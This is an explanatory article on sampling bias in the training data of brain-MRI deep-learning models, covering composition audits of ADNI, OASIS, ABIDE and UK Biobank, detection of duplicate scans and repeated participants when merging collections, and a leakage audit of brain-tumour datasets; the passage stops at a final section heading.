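# Sampling bias in the training sets of brain-imaging models: age, sex and repeated scans

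## What sampling bias is, and how a brain-scan model is trained and tested

A deep-learning model for brain imaging is a computer program that takes a scan of a person's brain, usually from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and returns a prediction, such as how likely the person is to have Alzheimer's disease. It learns the rules for making this prediction from hundreds or thousands of example scans, each labeled with a diagnosis. One common design, the convolutional neural network (CNN), also learns which image features to use, whereas older methods relied on measurements that an expert had chosen in advance, such as the volume of a brain region.

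What the model learns depends on whose scans it learns from. Sampling bias is a systematic difference, caused by how researchers gathered the data, between the people in a data set and the target population (the patients on whom clinicians mean to use the model). *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of collecting data based on convenience and availability, without enough thought for the clinical task and the patients.

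A small random sample may include too many men by chance, but that imbalance tends to shrink as the sample grows. Sampling bias is systematic, so it does not shrink if the extra people are recruited in the same way as the earlier ones. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* makes this point about brain studies of mental health. Findings need samples in the thousands to replicate, but a sample of that size can still miss much of the population, because most MRI scanners are in the cities and suburbs of western industrialised countries. *Statistical Learning Methods for Neuroimaging Data Analysis with Applications* lists common forms of the bias, including undercoverage (some people have little chance of entering the study), voluntary response (volunteers differ from people who decline) and survivorship (only those who live long enough and stay in contact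 supply later data).

A data set's composition is the share of it that belongs to each age band, sex, diagnosis and source, where a source is the study, hospital or scanner that a scan comes from. A subgroup is a set of participants who share a trait, such as women or people over 80.

### From recruitment to the clinic

Suppose a team wants a model that tells people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Each participant in its data set is one person, however many scans of that person it holds. A scan is one three-dimensional image of a brain from one session, and a slice is one two-dimensional layer of a scan. The numbers of participants, scans and slices in a data set can differ widely, since studies of ageing invite the same people back over many years.

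The makeup of a dataset depends on how its participants were recruited. Some studies set a quota for each diagnostic group, so the prevalence in their data (the share of participants who have the disease) reflects the quotas rather than how common the disease is. Other studies invite the general population, and few of their participants are ill. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, warn that the prevalence in a population study may differ from that among patients referred to a hospital.

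Many teams skip recruitment and download a public collection. The main ones for brain imaging are these:

- The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) has studied older people at sites in the United States and Canada since October 2004, and its first phase recruited 200 people with early Alzheimer's disease, 400 with mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia) and 200 controls, meaning people without the condition under study.
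- The Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS) offers four releases, of which the largest, OASIS-3, holds 2,842 MRI sessions from 1,378 people and draws on 30 years of projects at one research centre.
- The Australian Imaging, Biomarker and Lifestyle study (AIBL) began in 2006 with 768 healthy people, 133 with mild cognitive impairment and 211 with Alzheimer's disease, and it follows the protocols of the first phase of ADNI.
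- UK Biobank has scanned the brains and other organs of 100,000 volunteers from the general population and has begun to scan 60,000 of them again.
- The *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange* (ABIDE) pools scans that many sites had collected for their own studies, with 539 autistic people and 573 controls in its first release and 521 and 593 in its second.

*AI in imaging* cites a systematic review in which 71% of the published algorithms for diagnosis or prognosis in neurodegenerative disease relied on ADNI, so any bias in how ADNI recruits participants can affect much of the field.

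Each scan needs a label. In the dementia and autism collections, the label comes from clinicians' assessment of the living participant, and clinicians can be wrong. One aim of ADNI's second phase was to check its clinical diagnoses against the brains of participants who were autopsied.

The team then divides the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, and the team tunes it on the validation set. The team holds back the test set to measure the finished model's performance. A participant-level split puts all of a person's scans in the same set. If a team splits by scan instead, the same person can appear in both the training and test sets, and information from the test set reaches the model in training. This data leakage makes the measured performance too high. Varoquaux and Cheplygina explain that when both sets contain repeated measurements of a patient, the model learns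 to recognise the patient rather than the signs of the condition.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to lower the average error over the training set. Every scan counts equally in that average unless the team decides otherwise, so a subgroup that supplies 3% of the scans counts for 3% of the average. The team uses the error on the validation set to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training.

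The model returns a score, often between 0 and 1. The team picks a decision threshold, the score above which the model calls a scan abnormal. A lower threshold catches more ill people but raises more false alarms. The team then runs the model on the test set. A careful team also runs an external test on data from hospitals or studies that supplied no training data. Clinicians then use the model on new patients, who were not chosen to resemble the training set. Drukker and colleagues count 29 possible sources of bias between data collection and clinical use.

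### Measuring the errors

Take an invented test set of 200 participants with one scan each, of whom 50 have Alzheimer's disease.

| | Model calls the scan abnormal | Model calls the scan normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Healthy | 15 | 135 | 150 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, here 135 of 150, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of each class that the model classifies correctly. With two classes, it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 85%. Plain accuracy is the share of all participants whom the model classifies correctly, here 87.5%. It can make a poor model look good when one class is rare. A program that called every scan normal would reach 75% accuracy on these 200 people, but its balanced accuracy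 would be 50%, no better than guessing.

All of these figures change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a random ill person above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two ill people score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the ill person has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy person. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A good AUC does not show that the threshold suits everyone. If every score in one subgroup were too high by the same small amount, the AUC within that subgroup would stay the same, but its healthy members would receive more false alarms.

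A doctor whose patient is flagged also wants to know what share of flagged people are actually ill. In the table it is 40 of 55, or 73%. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is tested on 1,000 people of whom only 50 are ill, it flags 40 of the ill and 95 of the healthy. The share then drops to 30%, because the prevalence is 5% instead of 25%.

### How sampling bias does harm

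Sampling bias does harm in three ways, all of which can occur in one data set. A subgroup can be too rare for the model to learn its features. A trait such as age or sex can correlate with the diagnosis in the training data, so the model relies on the trait instead of signs of the disease. The test set can also have the same bias as the training set, so testing doesn't reveal the problem.

Rarity matters because the error in a subgroup tends to fall as the model trains on more examples from it. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose this approximation for the error in a subgroup g:

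error in g ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the subgroup and n is the number from everyone. The exponents p and q are positive. The constants σ and τ set how much each kind of data matters for that subgroup, and δ is a floor that more data cannot lower. The first term depends on the subgroup's own examples, while the second shrinks as n grows, because part of what the model learns from other people carries over to the subgroup. If a disease looked the same in every subgroup, σ would be close to zero and the makeup of the training set would hardly matter. Experiments have to measure how large σ is for age or sex in brain scans.

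If p is one half, for example, adding 50 examples lowers the first term by about 0.041σ² in a subgroup that had 50, and by less than 0.001σ² in a subgroup that had 1,000. The formula assumes independent examples, and repeated scans of the same person are not independent, so for brain data n_g is closer to the number of participants than to the number of scans.

A subgroup with many scans in the training data can still mislead a model if it provides a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) explains why shortcuts are hard to notice in medical images. In a well-known set of bird photographs, anyone can see that most land birds appear in front of land and most water birds in front of water. But people often cannot tell a patient's sex or race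 from a medical image, even though a model often can.

Suppose a training set has 200 people with Alzheimer's disease, 150 of them women, and 200 healthy people, 50 of them women. Women make up half of the set, yet a model that simply flagged every woman as ill would have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 75%. In a clinic where women are half of the ill and half of the healthy, both figures would drop to 50%. A real model would probably use signs of both disease and sex, so its figures would drop less and the fault would be harder to spot. The numbers of women and men therefore have to be balanced within each diagnosis, not just across the whole data set.

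Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, state the condition exactly. They split the content of an image into x_Z, the structures that the disease causes, and x_A, the features that reflect the subgroup. With y for the label, the data are unbiased if

p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A)

This condition means that once the signs of disease are known, the signs of age or sex add nothing to the prediction. Unequal prevalence breaks the condition, because a person's subgroup then changes their odds of having the disease. Whether a model should use that information depends on where the inequality comes from. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so age will still be informative in the clinic, whereas the surplus of women among the ill in the example came from recruitment and will not appear in the clinic. The training data look the same in either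 case, and Jones and Glocker argue that every method for measuring or removing bias relies on causal assumptions about the data, including ethical ones about which influences a model may keep.

A model can also use a scan's source as a shortcut. If most patients come from one hospital and most healthy people from another, the model can predict the diagnosis from traces the scanner leaves in the images. This link between source and diagnosis is called source confounding.

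Testing often fails to expose these faults because the usual test set is a random part of the same pool as the training set. The model that flagged every woman would again score 75% on test data from the same recruitment. Jones and Glocker illustrate this with an imaginary "perfect" model that has no error on its training data or on validation data from the same distribution, yet still reflects the bias in the data. Errors on a rare subgroup are also easy to miss. If people over 85 make up 3% of the test set, the model's errors on them barely change the average, and there may be too few of them for a separate score to be reliable.

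Varoquaux and Cheplygina therefore ask for test data that match the target population. An external test is a step towards that, but its value depends on how the new data differ from the old. ADNI and AIBL are on different continents, but AIBL has the same three diagnostic groups and follows ADNI's protocols. Good results on both show that a model works at new sites, but not that it works in an ordinary memory clinic.

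### Why one model scores differently in two populations

Rolf and colleagues write the error of a model in a whole population as a weighted average:

overall error = sum over subgroups of (share of the subgroup × error in the subgroup)

The subgroups must not overlap, and their shares must add up to 1. The overall error can change even when the model does not. If a model errs more often on people over 80 than on people in their sixties, its overall error will be higher in a clinic with many people over 80 than in a research study with few. A published error rate therefore depends on both the model and the mix of people in the test set. Anyone who knows the error in each subgroup can estimate the overall error in another population by using that population's shares.

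That estimate assumes that the error within each subgroup stays the same. It will be wrong if the new patients are at an earlier stage of the disease than the participants of the same age and sex, or if the new scanners produce different images. The formula also works only for measures that average over people, such as the error rate, or sensitivity if the subgroup shares are calculated among ill people only. It does not work for the AUC, which compares pairs of people, some of them from different subgroups.

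The composition of a dataset also affects missed cases and false alarms separately. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) discusses a study that found unequal error rates between groups of patients. When subgroups differ in age or prevalence, a single threshold should give them different sensitivities and false-alarm rates, even if the link between image and disease is the same in all of them. Labels that are less accurate for one subgroup distort that link, and a new threshold cannot be expected to correct it. Both causes can produce unequal errors, so error rates alone do not show which one is responsible.

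## Comparing the training set with the patients it is meant for

A team can look for sampling bias before it trains anything. It needs a table with one row per participant and a description of the patients the model is for. The comparison between them, a composition audit, goes in this order:

1. Name the target population: which patients, of what ages, in what kind of clinic and in which country.
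2. Count participants, not scans.
3. Cross-tabulate the participants by age band, sex, diagnosis and source.
4. Work out the prevalence for each combination of age band, sex and source.
5. Compare the share of the data set in each cell of the table with the same cell's share of the target population.
6. Record the release of the data and the date of the download.

### Naming the target and counting people

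"Older people" is too vague a target, because it covers both adults who have no complaints and patients at a memory clinic, many of whom have illnesses other than Alzheimer's disease. The target determines which figures the team should compare its data with. Ashford, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Screening and enrollment of underrepresented ethnocultural and educational populations*, compared ADNI's participants with US census figures for adults aged 60 and over, which suits a question about the general public. For a memory clinic, the clinic's own referral records are a better comparison. The participants in the fourth release of OASIS resemble such patients more closely than those in most public collections, because all 663 of them, aged 21 to 94, were assessed for memory disorders or dementia.

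The second step matters most where people return for further scans. OASIS-2 has 150 participants who made 373 visits, with three or four structural MRI images from each visit, so its 1,119 to 1,492 images represent 150 brains. Fourteen participants had no dementia at their first visit but had it at a later one, so counting by scan puts them in both diagnostic groups. The simplest rule is to use one visit per person for the audit. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) did this with ADNI in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, using a single scan from each participant. A team that plans to train on every scan should also count by scan, since people with many scans carry more weight in training.

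ADNI participants can continue from one phase of the study into the next. Weiner, Kanoria and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative and future clinical trials*, put total enrolment in the third phase at 1,084. Donohue, Hussen and colleagues (2026), in *Alzheimer's clinical research data via R packages*, list 696 people under the same phase in a table that has one record per person. The difference is probably people who had joined in an earlier phase, and adding up the phase totals would count them twice.

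### Crossing age, sex, diagnosis and source

The ADNI sample that Petersen and colleagues used shows why totals are not enough. They divided participants with mild cognitive impairment into those who developed Alzheimer's disease within five years (progressive) and those who did not (stable). The last column gives the share of participants scanned at 1.5 tesla, the weaker of the two magnet strengths, rather than 3 tesla.

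| Diagnosis | Participants | Women | Scanned at 1.5 tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 335 | 46% | 52% |
| Healthy controls | 648 | 56% | 34% |
| Progressive impairment | 254 | 41% | 72% |
| Stable impairment | 260 | 40% | 47% |

Women make up 49% of all 1,497 participants. Petersen and colleagues trained their models on the people with Alzheimer's disease and the healthy controls, and in these two groups combined, 30% of the women and 39% of the men have the disease. A model could therefore gain a little accuracy by predicting Alzheimer's disease more often for men. In some clinics, it would instead be right to predict it more often for women. In *The ICN-UN Battery*, a Colombian study of 760 people, women were 67% of the patients with Alzheimer's disease and 59% of the controls.

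The scanner is a larger problem in this sample. A program that labelled every 1.5-tesla scan of a person with mild cognitive impairment "progressive", without using any information about the brain, would have a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 53%, which is a balanced accuracy of 63%. The same method would reach a balanced accuracy of 59% for telling Alzheimer's disease from health. Magnet strength therefore belongs in the audit, along with the name of the study or hospital.

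The women with Alzheimer's disease or progressive impairment were also younger than the men, averaging 72 years compared with 76. The standard deviations, which measure how widely the ages spread around the average, were 6.5 years for the women and 7.9 for the men. If the ages followed a bell curve, about 11% of these women and 29% of these men would be over 80, or about 28 women and 97 men. The team should check this estimate by counting the real numbers from the participant table, but it suggests that a model might learn from few older women with the disease, even in one of the field's largest collections.

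An invented data set of 400 people shows how thoroughly totals can hide such a gap.

| | Women under 75 | Women 75 and over | Men under 75 | Men 75 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 95 | 5 | 45 | 55 | 200 |
| Healthy | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 200 |
| Prevalence | 76% | 7% | 60% | 44% | 50% |

Half of these people are women, half are ill and half are 75 or over. Women also make up half of each diagnostic group, so the data would pass a check of sex balance within each diagnosis. Yet only five women aged 75 or over have the disease, so a model could learn to treat older women's brains as healthy. On test data from the same pool, a model that missed the disease in all women of that age could still have a sensitivity of 97.5%. In a clinic where these women were 40% of the ill patients, its sensitivity could not exceed 60%.

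Each trait a team adds to the table leaves fewer people in each cell. Two sexes, four age bands, three diagnoses and five phases of ADNI make 120 cells, and ADNI's 3,032 participants would average only 25 in each. Broad age bands keep the cells larger, and printing the number of people beside each percentage shows which cells are small. An empty cell is still worth reporting, because the model will have no examples of those people.

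A simple way to compare a training set with its target population, and often a sufficient one, is to divide a group's share of the first by its share of the second. Ashford and colleagues found that 15% of the people who had enrolled in ADNI by late 2020 had 12 or fewer years of schooling, against 43.7% of Americans aged 60 and over. The ratio is 0.34, so ADNI had about a third as many such people as a representative sample of the same size would have.

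A second measure is the standardised mean difference, which divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread within them. *Temporalis muscle biomarkers from routine brain MRI and risk of dementia* used it to compare 750 ADNI participants with 532 from the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities study (ARIC), which recruited from the community instead of from clinics. For a share, the formula is

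difference = (p₁ − p₂) / √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / 2)

Women were 53% of the ARIC participants and 42% of the ADNI participants, a standardized difference of 0.11 / 0.50, or 0.22. The standardized difference for age was 0.37. Unlike the statistic in a significance test, this measure does not grow just because the samples are large. However, it compares only one trait at a time, so it would miss the older women in the invented table.

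### Who is in the common collections

Donohue and colleagues give the most recent full breakdown of ADNI, by the phase under which each participant is listed.

| Phase | Participants | Women | Mean age at entry | Dementia at entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI1 | 819 | 42% | 75.2 | 24% |
| ADNI-GO | 131 | 46% | 71.6 | 0% |
| ADNI2 | 790 | 48% | 72.7 | 19% |
| ADNI3 | 696 | 55% | 70.7 | 11% |
| ADNI4 | 596 | 62% | 69.1 | 10% |
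| All | 3,032 | 50% | 72.2 | 16% |

The overall figure of 50% women comes from pooling early participants, who were more often men, with recent ones, who are more often women. Early participants were also older and more often ill than recent ones. ADNI1 and ADNI2 supplied 72% of the people who had dementia at entry, and ADNI3 and ADNI4 supplied 57% of those with normal cognition. Scanners changed over the same years. Weiner and colleagues report that many sites were moving to 3-tesla machines during ADNI2 and that all scanners were 3-tesla by ADNI3. These simultaneous changes in participants and scanners probably explain much of the link between magnet strength and diagnosis in the Petersen sample.

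These shares will keep changing as ADNI recruits for its fourth phase, which began enrolling in 2023 and plans to take up to 1,500 people at more than 60 centres. ADNI's sex ratio is also not typical of American dementia research. *Development of Alzheimer's disease risk score for future integrated primary care* used data from 666 ADNI participants and 4,876 from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, which pools data from research centres across the United States. Women made up 44% of the ADNI group and 66% of the Coordinating Center group.

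OASIS-3 has 755 people with normal cognition and 622 at some stage of cognitive decline, aged 42 to 95. Its public summary does not break them down by sex, so a team has to count them from the participant files. The oldest release, OASIS-1, covers ages 18 to 96, but all 100 of its participants with Alzheimer's disease are over 60. A model trained on all 416 people could use age as a proxy for diagnosis and label every young brain as free of the disease without learning anything about it.

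Participants in the first release of ABIDE, the autism collection, are 7 to 64 years old, with a median age of 14.7, and about 85% are male. Some of the sex imbalance reflects the target population, since boys are diagnosed with autism more often than girls. A training set should be compared with the patients the model will be used on, who may not be split equally by sex. But ABIDE offers few useful examples for a clinic that assesses adult women.

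UK Biobank volunteers tend to be healthier than the general population. The study invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% of them joined. In the *American Journal of Epidemiology* (2017), Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues found that the volunteers were less likely than the general population to smoke or be obese, and that they reported fewer illnesses. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was 46% lower among men and 56% lower among women. A team that takes its healthy controls from UK Biobank and its patients from a hospital may therefore measure differences in general health as well as the disease.

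### Why research volunteers differ from clinic patients

Much of the difference is deliberate. According to Weiner and colleagues, ADNI's entry rules were meant to select healthy controls and people with relatively "pure" Alzheimer's disease, and to exclude people with other conditions that affect thinking. This makes changes over time easier to measure, which suits a study meant to improve drug trials. *Enhancing Alzheimer Disease Detection Using Neuropsychiatric Symptoms* lists some of the rules. Participants must be 55 to 90 years old, in good general health and have at least a sixth-grade education. They must also score low on a depression scale and on the Hachinski scale, which doctors use to judge whether strokes or poor blood supply may be causing a dementia. People who cannot tolerate an MRI scanner, for example because of claustrophobia, are also excluded.

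ADNI also leaves out other causes of dementia, including vascular disease, frontotemporal degeneration and Lewy body disease. A model trained on ADNI to separate Alzheimer's disease from health has had no training on patients with these conditions, but a memory clinic will still use it to score them. Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues (2026), in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, found ADNI data in 160 of the 278 studies they reviewed, so the gap is common.

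It is less certain how much the entry rules explain. Weiner and colleagues call strict criteria the primary obstacle to a representative sample, and add that people from ethnic minorities and people with little schooling tend to have more of the illnesses that disqualify a volunteer. Ashford and colleagues found only a small effect at the screening visit. Of those with 12 or fewer years of schooling, 40% failed screening, against 34% of the others. This lowered the less-schooled group's share from 16% of the people screened to 15% of those enrolled. Failure rates did not differ significantly between minority and white volunteers. Most of the gap with the census figure of 43.7% must therefore have opened before screening, when people heard about the study, decided whether to volunteer or spoke to staff who knew the criteria, so relaxing the rules at screening alone would not close it.

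For its fourth phase, ADNI aimed to draw 50% to 60% of new participants from under-represented groups. The share of white participants fell from 93% in ADNI1 to 50% in ADNI4, but average schooling rose only from 15.5 to 15.8 years. *The ADNI4 Digital Study* reported that in an early trial of online recruitment for this phase, 45% of recruits came from minority groups but only 4% had 12 or fewer years of schooling. ADNI has since set up a sub-study for up to 200 people, which recruits partly through community health centres and centres for older adults.

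A different mix of people can also change how one trait relates to another. Gianattasio and colleagues (2021) estimated the same set of associations in ADNI and in ARIC, and between 27% and 34% of them differed significantly, more than chance would produce. One was the association between *APOE* ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease. Carriers had 2.8 times the odds of having amyloid in ARIC and 8.6 times the odds in ADNI. The analysis did not test an image model, but it weakens the assumption that error rates measured within each age and sex group of a research cohort will hold for the same groups elsewhere. Matching the share of each group is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient.

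### Recording the release

A composition audit describes one version of a data set, and public collections change. In March 2026, ADNI (2026) announced that it had removed all data from 78 participants after a review raised serious concerns about the quality of the data, above all the cognitive and functional assessments. ADNI strongly advised researchers not to use these participants' data in any analysis, and asked authors who had submitted papers using the data to revise them. The 78 participant codes all begin with 381_S_, so a team with an older download can find and remove these participants.

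Donohue and colleagues published their breakdown in January 2026, two months before the withdrawal. If it included all 78 people, they made up 2.6% of the total, too few to change the overall share of women much, but they could matter far more in a subgroup of 25. Anyone who repeats an older experiment on the current release may also get a different result from the same code, because the training and test sets have changed.

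Images can change while the list of participants stays the same. In May 2026, ADNI found that software had put the layers of some images in the wrong order and given them the wrong timings. The fault affected 140 series, about 16% of those available for one type of scan. ADNI said it would replace them under new image numbers.

Teams may count participants differently even when they give the correct date. *Encoding Discordance in the Alzheimer's Disease A/T/N Framework* gives 5,396 ADNI participants on 24 October 2024, more than the 3,032 in the later table. The larger figure may include people whom ADNI screened but never enrolled. Ashford and colleagues showed that ADNI had screened 3,739 people and enrolled 2,286 by the end of 2020.

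A useful record of the data includes the download date, the release, the rule for counting someone as a participant, and the full list of participant and image codes in each of the training, validation and test sets. For ADNI, part of this is automatic, because the data package that Donohue and colleagues maintain stores the date they obtained the data and is updated every quarter. The list of codes is more valuable, because it lets the team rebuild the cross-tabulation after a withdrawal and see which cells lost people.

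## Merging data from several sources without counting people twice

A composition audit often shows that some groups have too few people, and the quickest way to fill them is to add another collection. A team with five older women who have Alzheimer's disease in one study may find twenty more in another. A second collection also adds other scanners and hospitals, which can make a model less dependent on how one scanner's images look.

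Merging can cause three faults. The same image may appear twice, perhaps at a different size. The same person may appear under two identifiers, with a different scan under each. The sources may also contribute different shares of ill people, which creates source confounding. Each fault needs its own check, because a search for copied images misses a person who had two scans, and a search for repeated people doesn't reveal that all the healthy ones came from one hospital.

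### Overlaps between well-known collections

OASIS advises researchers not to combine OASIS-1, OASIS-2 and OASIS-3, but allows them to add OASIS-4 to any of the others. It gives no reason, but a likely one is that the first three collections grew out of studies at the same university, so the same volunteer may appear in more than one.

The same person can also appear in data from different organisations. In May 2025, ADNI (2025) confirmed that some of its participants are also in the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center's data, because they had also enrolled in a study at one of the research centres that supply the Coordinating Center. ADNI was answering a question about participants who had been autopsied, but it added that it was looking for ways to link the overlapping people in its other kinds of data too. Until it does, a team that trains a model on ADNI and tests it on the Coordinating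 Center's scans may be testing on people who were also in the training set.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories*, describe how one person can end up with several identifiers. A study may issue new identifiers with a new release to protect privacy, while the old ones remain in earlier downloads. UK Biobank gives each approved research project its own random identifiers, so two teams cannot use them to match participants. Some volunteers join several studies, and one was screened at seven or more sites within 12 months. When one archive copies data from another, it also copies any duplicates.

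Li and colleagues searched an archive that merges 21 data sets and holds 95,129 scans under 40,218 participant identifiers. They found 1,316 groups of identical scans, 56% of which spanned more than one data set. They also found 1,275 groups of identifiers in which all the identifiers seemed to belong to one person. These groups contained 2,570 identifiers, or 6.4% of the total, and 82% of the groups spanned more than one data set.

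If each group is one person, the archive counts about 1,300 people too many, or about 3%, but these people can affect a larger share of a test set. If a team randomly assigns 80% of the identifiers to training and 20% to testing, a person with two identifiers has a 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% chance of being in both sets. About 400 of the 1,275 people would then be in both, and they would account for about 5% of the 8,000 identifiers in the test set. Holding back one whole data set as an external test does not solve the problem, because most of the links are between identifiers in different data sets.

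### Finding copied images and repeated people

The easiest check for copied images is an exact hash, a short code computed from the data. Identical data always give the same code, so the team can find copies by looking for repeated codes. It should hash the image values instead of the file, because two files can hold the same image with different headers or compression. Li and colleagues turned every scan to one standard orientation and then hashed its voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. In a trial on 100 scans, the method matched all 300 copies, including those with altered headers or a flipped orientation. But changing a single voxel produced a new code every time, so an exact hash misses copies whose voxel values were changed by resizing or compression.

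A perceptual hash tolerates such changes. It shrinks the image, records the coarse pattern of light and dark, usually as 64 bits, and treats two images as copies if only a few bits differ. *Reliable Brain Tumor Classification Without Metadata* (Saifullah, Baldauf and Sakumura, 2025) recommends this method for public brain-tumour collections. But scans of the same body part have similar poses and dark backgrounds, so the hash can mistake different scans for copies. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) tested a common setting, which allows five differing bits, on a collection of children's chest X-rays. The hash flagged 93% of the test images as copies of training images, although exact and pixel-level checks had found no copies between the two sets.

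False matches also damage the split between training and validation data. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, first grouped brain-tumour images by perceptual hash alone, to keep each group in one set. False matches chained 1,500 training images into a single group and left only 180 images for validation.

Image correlation is a stricter test. Vangala and colleagues shrank each image to 64 × 64 pixels and calculated, for images a and b,

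ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

The sums run over the pixels, and ā and b̄ are the average brightness of each image. The value is 1 when the images differ only in overall brightness and contrast. Vangala and colleagues counted a pair as copies if it scored 0.98 or more. Pairs that aren't copies can also score high, so the threshold needs checking. The median test image scored 0.919 with its closest training image in the largest brain collection and 0.900 in the X-ray collection. In the brain collection, 460 test images met the 0.98 threshold and 432 met a threshold of 0.995, so the exact choice made little difference.

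Asare combined the two methods, using the perceptual hash to pick 8,922 candidate pairs from about 26 million possible ones and correlation to confirm 5,786 of them. Ten confirmed pairs had different diagnoses, so the search also revealed labelling errors.

Two scans of one person from different years are not copies, and linking them requires a comparison of anatomy. Li and colleagues did this in five steps:

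1. Align each scan to a standard brain, remove the skull and even out the brightness.
2. Pass the scan to a network that has learned to give scans of the same person similar codes of 512 numbers each.
3. Find the 500 closest codes for each scan, discard those that already share its identifier, and keep the pairs above a similarity threshold.
4. Have a person look at each remaining pair and answer yes, no or maybe.
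5. Join all the identifiers that a "yes" connects, and give the group one label.

The team can then count each group as one participant and keep it within one set. In the large archive, the network proposed 9,802 pairs. In four and a half hours, one reviewer accepted 5,123 of them, rejected 4,458 and left 221 open. The process recovered all 54 pairs that genetic data had already linked. Human review mattered because the similarity score did not settle every case. The reviewer accepted one pair that scored 0.956 but was unsure about another that scored 0.972.

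The method can mistake identical twins for one person. Li and colleagues have also not specifically tested it on brains with severe degeneration, which matters for a dementia data set. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues, 2026) offers some reassurance about degeneration. Using standard alignment and plain image similarity, the study almost perfectly matched scans of 227 people, including people with dementia, who were scanned in both the first and second phases of ADNI. Most of the gaps between scans were one to three years, so longer intervals are less well tested.

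Sharma and colleagues see this success in matching scans as a privacy threat, since anyone who matches two scans can also combine the health records attached to them. They used only links that the studies had supplied. A team that plans to search for duplicates should first check that its data agreements allow it.

### An audit of three brain-tumour collections

Vangala and colleagues applied several of these checks to public collections of brain MRI slices often used for tumour classification. The largest, Nickparvar, has 5,600 training slices and 1,600 test slices, labelled glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. It combines slices from three older collections, figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H. They also checked SARTAJ itself (3,264 slices) and Navoneel (253 slices, labelled only tumour or no tumour).

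In Nickparvar, 28.8% of the test slices had a near-copy in the training set, although no two files were identical. In SARTAJ, 22.3% of the test slices were identical to a training file and 65.7% had a near-copy. Nickparvar also contained 83% of SARTAJ and 49% of Navoneel, so if a study trained on Nickparvar and used SARTAJ as an external test set, most of the test images would come from the collection it trained on. After removing every overlap, Vangala and colleagues had 559 SARTAJ slices and 130 Navoneel slices left.

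The Nickparvar files have no patient identifiers, but the figshare originals do. By matching the two, Vangala and colleagues traced 201 of the 1,600 test slices to a patient. For 192 of them (95.5%), the training set included another slice from the same patient. Removing duplicate images does not fix this, because neighbouring slices are different images. Li and Oluwadare (2026) found in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* that the original figshare release contains no exact duplicates, yet models scored higher on it when the training and test sets shared patients.

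To test for source confounding, Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier on each image's width and height, file size, colour mode and JPEG compression settings, but not on the anatomy it showed. The classifier distinguished tumour from no tumour on the test set with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. On all four classes it reached 0.652, where guessing gives 0.25. The same kind of classifier scored 0.496 on the test set of the X-ray collection, no better than chance.

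They then trained nine neural networks on Nickparvar, repeating the training with different random seeds. They measured balanced accuracy on the four classes using three test sets: the official one, the same set without its 460 copied slices, and the 559 SARTAJ slices that did not overlap with Nickparvar.

| Network | Official test set | Copies removed | SARTAJ, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
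| Small hand-designed CNN | 0.589 | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.830 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.893 |
| VGG-16 | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.933 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.903 |
| Swin-T | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.935 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.891 |
| Average | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.857 |

After the copies were removed, the average score rose by 0.009, and the weakest networks gained the most. On the SARTAJ slices, the average was 0.030 below the official score. Vangala and colleagues write that three networks did better on these slices than on the official test set, but according to their figures only ResNet-18 did.

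The SARTAJ result is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 559 slices are not in Nickparvar, but they come from a collection that supplied part of it. This is therefore not a true external test, and the slices may carry the same traces of scanners and processing. SARTAJ is also known to contain wrongly labelled gliomas, which could lower scores for reasons unrelated to the networks.

### Why a stable score does not show that the data are sound

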